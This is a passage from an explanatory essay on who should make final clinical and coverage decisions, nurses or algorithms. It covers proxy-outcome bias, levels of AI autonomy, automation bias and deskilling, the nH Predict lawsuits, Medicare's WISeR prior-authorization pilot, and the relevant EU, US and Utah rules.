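Suppose the hospital with five places looks at 100 patients who, like C, often miss appointments. Forty are in high need. Only 10 have high costs, and all 10 are among those 40. The model has learned to predict cost and rates all 100 patients as low. A nurse phones everyone and overrides the model for 40 patients. Of the patients she picks, 35 are in high need, including nine of the 10 with high costs, and five are not.

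| | Correct when judged by need | Correct when judged by cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 60 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Nurse | 90 of 100 | 68 of 100 |

Judged by patients' need, the nurse does far better than the algorithm. But the hospital has recorded only cost, and by that measure 31 of her 40 overrides count as mistakes, including 26 that were justified by need. A deferral rule trained on these data will learn that she is unreliable about patients who miss appointments, and will stop referring those patients to her. More data would only reinforce this error. Eventually the hospital would have no new judgements from her about such patients, so it could not detect the error.

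Meehl's method of counting has the same weakness. An actuary who checked how often the nurse was right when she said "this one is different" would count 9 successes in 40 and advise the hospital to ignore her. The test for extra information could also miss what she knows, because it detects only information about the recorded outcome. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not be the real objective and warn against treating their test as a recommendation to automate.

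A poor proxy can also favour clinicians. If the label is whether staff enrolled a patient last year, a nurse who makes the same choices as those staff will look nearly perfect, even if the choices were bad. In the bleeding study, if being in hospital made an urgent procedure more likely, some unnecessary admissions would have counted as correct. A deferral rule trained on such labels would send clinicians too many cases.

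The hospital can guard against both errors by finding out who was right in the cases where the nurse and the model disagree. Where they agree, they are either both right or both wrong, so those cases can't show which to trust. In this example, they disagree about 40 patients. A second nurse could visit those 40 and assess how much help each needs, without knowing the first nurse's opinion, the model's score or the patients' costs. If she agreed with the first nurse about 35 of them, the hospital would have good reason to let nurses override the model for patients who miss appointments, unless both nurses shared a mistaken idea of who needs help.

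## Responsibility, values and law in the final decision

Accuracy figures alone can't settle whether a nurse or the model should decide about C. Even if the second nurse's visits had shown that the model estimated need more accurately than the first nurse, some people would still want a nurse to decide, because C's family can ask her to explain her decision. Others would want the model to decide even if the visits had favoured the nurse, because it treats similar patients alike and nurses are short of time.

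### Five levels of autonomy

People who argue about the "final decision" often have different arrangements in mind. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) divides these arrangements into five levels. Neither author is the Liu whose team described extra-care programmes. The examples in the table are invented.

| Level | What the system does | In the extra-care programme |
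|---|---|---|
| A0, informational support | Presents information | Lists each patient's missed appointments |
| A1, advisory decision support | Recommends a decision | Suggests five patients, and a nurse chooses whom to enrol |
| A2, human-confirmed execution | Prepares an action that a person must approve | Fills in A's enrolment form for a nurse to sign |
| A3, bounded delegated action | Acts within set limits without approval for each case | Enrols patients who score above 0.9 and leaves the other places to a nurse |
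| A4, adaptive autonomous management | Manages a task over time and adapts what it does | Enrols patients, changes how often they get calls and ends their places |

At A0 and A1 the system only informs or advises, and A4 is the closest to full automation. Liu and Liu pay most attention to the boundary between A1 and A2, where the system starts preparing actions that are ready to carry out, and the boundary between A2 and A3, where it starts carrying them out without anyone authorising the particular case at the time.

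A level describes one task and one action in one workflow, so the same software can be at A1 in one hospital and at A3 in another. Approval at A2 has to be informed and specific to the case, so a nurse who signs fifty enrolment forms with one click has not given it, even if the hospital's policy calls that approval.

Liu and Liu want hospitals to write down what a system may do and under what conditions, much as they do for a new member of staff, and to support each permission with evidence from the place where the system is used. If the evidence no longer holds, the hospital should reduce or suspend the system's authority. They think A1 or A2 may remain the right level for some tasks, and don't treat A4 as the goal. Their scheme is a proposal, and nobody yet knows whether different people would assign the same system to the same level.

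### The case for clinicians

According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), the physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman accept that AI can already match or exceed doctors at some tasks, such as making diagnoses from written cases. They defend the clinician's role on grounds other than accuracy, arguing that someone must answer for the result, that patients' own goals must count, and that the technically correct answer often leaves out something important.

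They describe the clinician's lasting role as "owning the risk of acting under uncertainty" and answering for the decision. In their view, a clinician who must answer for the result weighs the options differently from a system that faces no consequences. A clinician who expects to see the patient again also considers which choices would preserve the relationship if things went badly. If C doesn't get a place and ends up in intensive care, C's daughter can demand an explanation from the nurse, and the nurse could lose her licence.

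Supporters of automation can reply that people can be held responsible for decisions they didn't make. Hospital managers already answer for rules they don't apply themselves, and a court could order a hospital or a manufacturer to compensate patients for a model's mistakes. Having a stake in the outcome can also distort a decision. Aiersilan points out that a doctor may be liable both for relying on a wrong AI recommendation and for failing to use an accurate AI tool. The doctor might then choose whatever is easiest to defend in court.

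Parsons and Rodman add that ownership is real "only when the clinician still reasons about the decision" and has a stake in it. Their argument therefore supports a nurse who thinks about C's case, but not one who only signs a list.

Aiersilan would treat the doctor and the AI as a single responsible entity. The law usually separates a doctor's negligence, a hospital's responsibility for its staff and a manufacturer's responsibility for a defective product, but these are hard to tell apart when a doctor and a program produce a diagnosis together. However, software can't pay damages or lose a licence, so unless the law also says how much liability the hospital and the manufacturer bear, the doctor could end up liable for the AI's errors as well as their own. Aiersilan does want hospitals to protect doctors from liability when they override a flawed recommendation.

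The argument from values starts from the fact that most treatments carry risks, and patients differ in which risks they will accept. A man with heart disease might refuse the operation that gives him the best chance of living another five years because he does not want to risk missing his daughter's wedding next month, and no dataset can show that he is wrong to refuse.

A critic could answer that a questionnaire can record the man's wishes for a model to use, while a doctor may substitute her own priorities. Parsons and Rodman's best response is that many people don't know what they want until someone has explained the choices to them. That is a strong reason to have a clinician in the conversation, but the man himself should then decide about his operation, with the clinician advising him.

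The five places are different because C and G may both want one. A nurse who knows C will find it hard to weigh C's claim fairly against G's. The hospital has to decide openly whether to prioritize sicker patients or those more likely to benefit, and then apply the same rule to everyone. Either a nurse or a program could apply the rule.

Parsons and Rodman's remaining premise is that guidelines and trials reflect the people researchers studied. Real patients often have other illnesses, difficult circumstances or different goals, so departing from the technically correct answer "is often good medicine". This resembles the argument against proxy outcomes and has a similar limit, because developers can add a factor they know is missing from the target, and clinicians leave things out too. In the 2019 study of the care-management program, doctors who reviewed the scores corrected little of the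 bias.

However, an omission can be corrected only after someone notices it, and a clinician who meets the patient has a chance to do so. That chance is much smaller for a clinician who sees only the record the model has already used.

### The case for algorithms

A fixed model gives the same record the same score at the start and end of a shift, whereas the eleven Glasgow consultants graded identical snapshots very differently. The hospital can also test whether a patient's address affects the score by changing only the address in the data, but it can't repeat a nurse's decision in that way.

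Consistency also spreads mistakes. A nurse who wrongly believes that people who miss appointments can't be very ill harms her own patients, and a colleague may correct her. A model that has learned the same error harms such patients at every hospital that uses it. Not all AI systems are consistent, though. Aiersilan notes that some give different answers when run again on the same input.

A more practical argument for using a model is that it saves clinicians' time. Suppose 3,000 patients are eligible for the programme and a nurse needs 20 minutes to assess each one. Assessing them all would take 1,000 hours, or more than six months of full-time work, to fill five places. Without a model, nobody would consider most of these patients, probably including C, who has stopped coming to the clinic.

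This shows that the hospital needs help with screening, but not that the model should make the final choice. If the model produced a shortlist of 20 patients, a nurse could assess them all in under seven hours. She would still miss anyone the model left off the list, so the hospital would have to set aside some of her time for people with low scores.

Human approval can also become a formality. Aiersilan describes automation bias, in which people defer to a machine's confident output even when it is badly wrong. In insurance, pressure to process claims quickly may have the same effect. In *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, Potter (2026) reports that a lawsuit against the American insurer Cigna alleges that a system called PxDx let the company's doctors deny claims in batches at about one a second, which is too fast for anyone to read a medical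 record.

If a doctor's approval is only a formality, her signature misleads patients into thinking she considered their case and exposes her to blame for errors she had no time to find. Supporters of automation can argue that it would be more honest to call such decisions automated and hold the company responsible for them.

Supporters of clinicians can reply that the company should give its doctors more time. Aiersilan recommends interfaces that require clinicians to justify agreeing with the AI as well as disagreeing. A hospital could also have the nurse record her own view before she sees the score, and occasionally show her an old case that the model is known to have got wrong. If she approves the model's output in those cases too, her review isn't protecting anyone. Counting her overrides wouldn't be enough, since the count could be low just because the model is usually right.

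Even a conscientious clinician may get worse at checking if she rarely decides alone. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors did without AI before and after four Polish centres began using it to spot growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of the fall.

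A hospital could easily miss a loss of skill among its clinicians. Suppose a model makes ten serious errors for every 1,000 patients and a nurse catches six, leaving four uncorrected. After several years of approving the model's recommendations, she catches only three, leaving seven uncorrected. The model is as accurate as before, so a hospital that monitors only the model will see no change.

*Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports that hospitals have begun to introduce safeguards meant to preserve doctors' skills and independent judgement. One option is to have clinicians decide a share of cases without the model, which keeps them in practice and lets the hospital measure their skill each year. But if the model is better than unaided clinicians, patients in this group will get worse decisions. Loss of skill is a reason not to assume that a human check will keep working, and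 it can also be a reason to limit how much clinicians hand over to the model.

### How many days of care a patient should need

Some American insurers have used predictions from a tool called nH Predict to help decide how long older people can stay in rehabilitation. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to traditional Medicare, the federal health insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over. The tool came from naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, says it compares a patient with about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need.

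Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died, and his estate became the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit that began in November 2023. *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* (Payerchin, 2023) reported that the lawsuit could involve thousands of people in 21 states.

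How long earlier patients stayed is a poor guide to how much care they needed, because it also depended on what their insurers would pay for. An experienced clinician could allow for that if free to depart from the estimate. But Potter writes that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the projected days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline.

If the target applied to each patient, a projection of 20 days would leave less than five hours of leeway. If it applied to the average, staff could keep one patient longer only by sending others home sooner. In either case, the tool would have strongly influenced the decision, even though it was nominally advisory.

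UnitedHealth has said that nH Predict is only a guide, and that its medical directors make coverage decisions using Medicare's criteria. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the plaintiffs' claims but let those for breach of contract and bad faith continue. The plan's documents had told members that clinical staff and physicians made these decisions, so a central issue is whether they did. By September 2026 UnitedHealth had had to hand over internal information, and the case was still going on. Humana, which also used the tool, faces a similar class action.

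The 90% error rate often reported in the news for nH Predict comes from the complaint, which alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Nobody reviewed the other 99,800 denials again, which makes this a case of selective labels. Patients probably appeal when they have a strong case, so the true error rate is likely to be below 90%, but we can't tell from the appeals how far below.

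Figures for Medicare Advantage as a whole have the same gap. According to Potter, these plans denied 3.2 million requests for approval in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the denials and won more than 80% of those appeals. About one denial in ten was therefore reversed, but nobody knows how many of the others should have been.

### The Medicare pilot in six states

Traditional Medicare rarely required doctors to get approval before treating a patient. That changed in January 2026 for certain services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Under a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), private companies use AI and similar tools to review requests for treatments such as steroid injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, chose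 services with a history of fraud, waste or inappropriate use.

A doctor can ask for approval in advance, or treat the patient first and have a company review the claim before Medicare pays. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* states that technology alone can't refuse a request and that a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. CMS also wants the companies to approve requests automatically wherever possible. The software could therefore approve requests alone, which is A3 in Liu and Liu's terms, while refusals would stay at A2 because they need a person.

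GAO's *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), a legal decision from the audit office of Congress, explains that a Medicare administrative contractor, not the clinician who reviews the refusal, formally denies the claim. The contractor is a private insurer that processes claims for the government, and it follows the reviewing company's decision. A patient who wants to know who refused her injection could therefore be referred to the company's clinician, the company, the contractor, or CMS, which set up the arrangement. GAO concluded that the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some claims to the companies.

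The companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves when they refuse a request or a claim. CMS defends this in *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*. A company gets at most one payment per patient for a given service, and none if the doctor succeeds with a new request or the patient wins on appeal. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like, at the company's expense, and can ask to discuss it with another clinician. CMS also audits decisions, cuts the pay of companies that are inaccurate or slow, and can remove them from the pilot. It says the rules on what Medicare covers haven't changed, and that the pilot protects patients from procedures that could hurt them without helping.

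These safeguards work best when somebody challenges a refusal. If wrong refusals in the pilot were reversed only as often as denials in Medicare Advantage, a company would keep its payment for about nine in ten of them unless an audit caught the error. More may be reversed in the pilot, since resubmitting a request is easier than appealing. Much also depends on how carefully the clinicians review each refusal. The law firm Reed Smith noted that, at a briefing in July 2025, CMS officials did not clarify what this review had to involve.

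The launch went badly. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for records of the pilot. Its article, Cohen (2026), *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, describes widespread delays and denials, as well as reports of harm to patients. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* quotes letters in which CMS warned four of the six companies. In February, 459 cases in New Jersey were waiting for a decision letter, some for up to 23 days, although the limit was three. CMS also questioned "denial patterns" at the company handling Washington's requests.

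A survey of 16 Washington hospitals found that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that hospitals had previously completed in about two. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that doctors and patients called the trial "horrendous". Two of the companies replied to CMS that most of the problems came from the start-up period and that they had fixed them. As Hanson points out, the letters don't show that anyone lost care they needed.

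Researchers have measured how much care fell, which is a different question. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) reports a comparison of the six pilot states with the rest of the country from 2024 to mid-2026. In the pilot's first six months, patients got 15% fewer steroid injections than expected and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted services. The gap was widest in the first three months. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, reports no significant change in services outside the pilot, so a general fall in treatment is an unlikely explanation. The data included patients without Medicare, so the effect on Medicare patients may have been larger.

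Levin-Scherz regards all the targeted procedures as low-value care, though some patients might benefit from them. Hannah Neprash, who led the study, said it can't yet show whether the missing care was "wasteful or necessary". Medicare saves the same amount whether a refused injection was needed or useless, so researchers would have to follow patients whose requests the companies refused and compare their pain, mobility and later treatment with those of similar patients in other states.

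The pilot's future is uncertain. In May 2026, GAO found that CMS should have submitted it to Congress before it took effect. In June, a House committee approved a ban on funding it, but the bill stalled. In July, the Senate voted along party lines to reject an attempt to end it (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). The temporary spending law that keeps the pilot running expires on 11 December 2026.

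### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. High-risk systems include many AI medical devices and systems that prioritise patients for emergency care. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article doesn't generally require a person to approve every decision, so it could allow a system to act without approval if someone can intervene effectively.

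These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must use medical information to advise a health professional, and must not analyse medical images or signals. The professional must also be able to review the basis for the advice, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. In January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relaxed its guidance on this exemption, saying it did not intend to enforce the device rules against otherwise exempt software that gives a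 single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA had expected such software to offer several options.

The exemption depends on whether a clinician can check the software's advice, but a hospital may still give her no time to do so. It doesn't cover software that acts by itself or advises patients directly. The FDA can still authorise autonomous products. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes and gives a result without a doctor interpreting the images. IDx-DR only decides whether an adult with diabetes should see an eye specialist or be tested again in a year.

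Coverage denials come under different rules. Under a California law in force since January 2025, only a physician or another competent licensed professional may deny care as medically unnecessary. The law also forbids AI tools to base a determination solely on group data. Every prediction model learns from groups, but the rule at least requires insurers to consider the patient's own history and circumstances. The law applies to state-regulated health plans and insurers, so it doesn't govern traditional Medicare.

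Federal rules likewise require a physician or another suitable professional to review a Medicare Advantage plan's medical-necessity denials. In February 2024, three months after the nH Predict lawsuit began, CMS told plans that a predicted length of stay can't by itself justify ending someone's care. Neither rule sets a minimum time for the review, so a very quick review might still comply.

*Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Utah was the first state to let an AI chatbot, from the company Doctronic, renew prescriptions without a doctor, and that the state's medical board wants the pilot halted. State and federal laws technically don't allow this, but *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Utah waived the requirements and that the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

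*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October 2026 three more companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI, had pilots in the state, and two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on. Letting a chatbot renew a prescription delegates fairly little, because a clinician originally chose the drug. But the patient's kidneys may have got worse since then, or she may have started taking something that interacts with the drug, and the chatbot can take account of such changes only if they are in her record or she mentions them.
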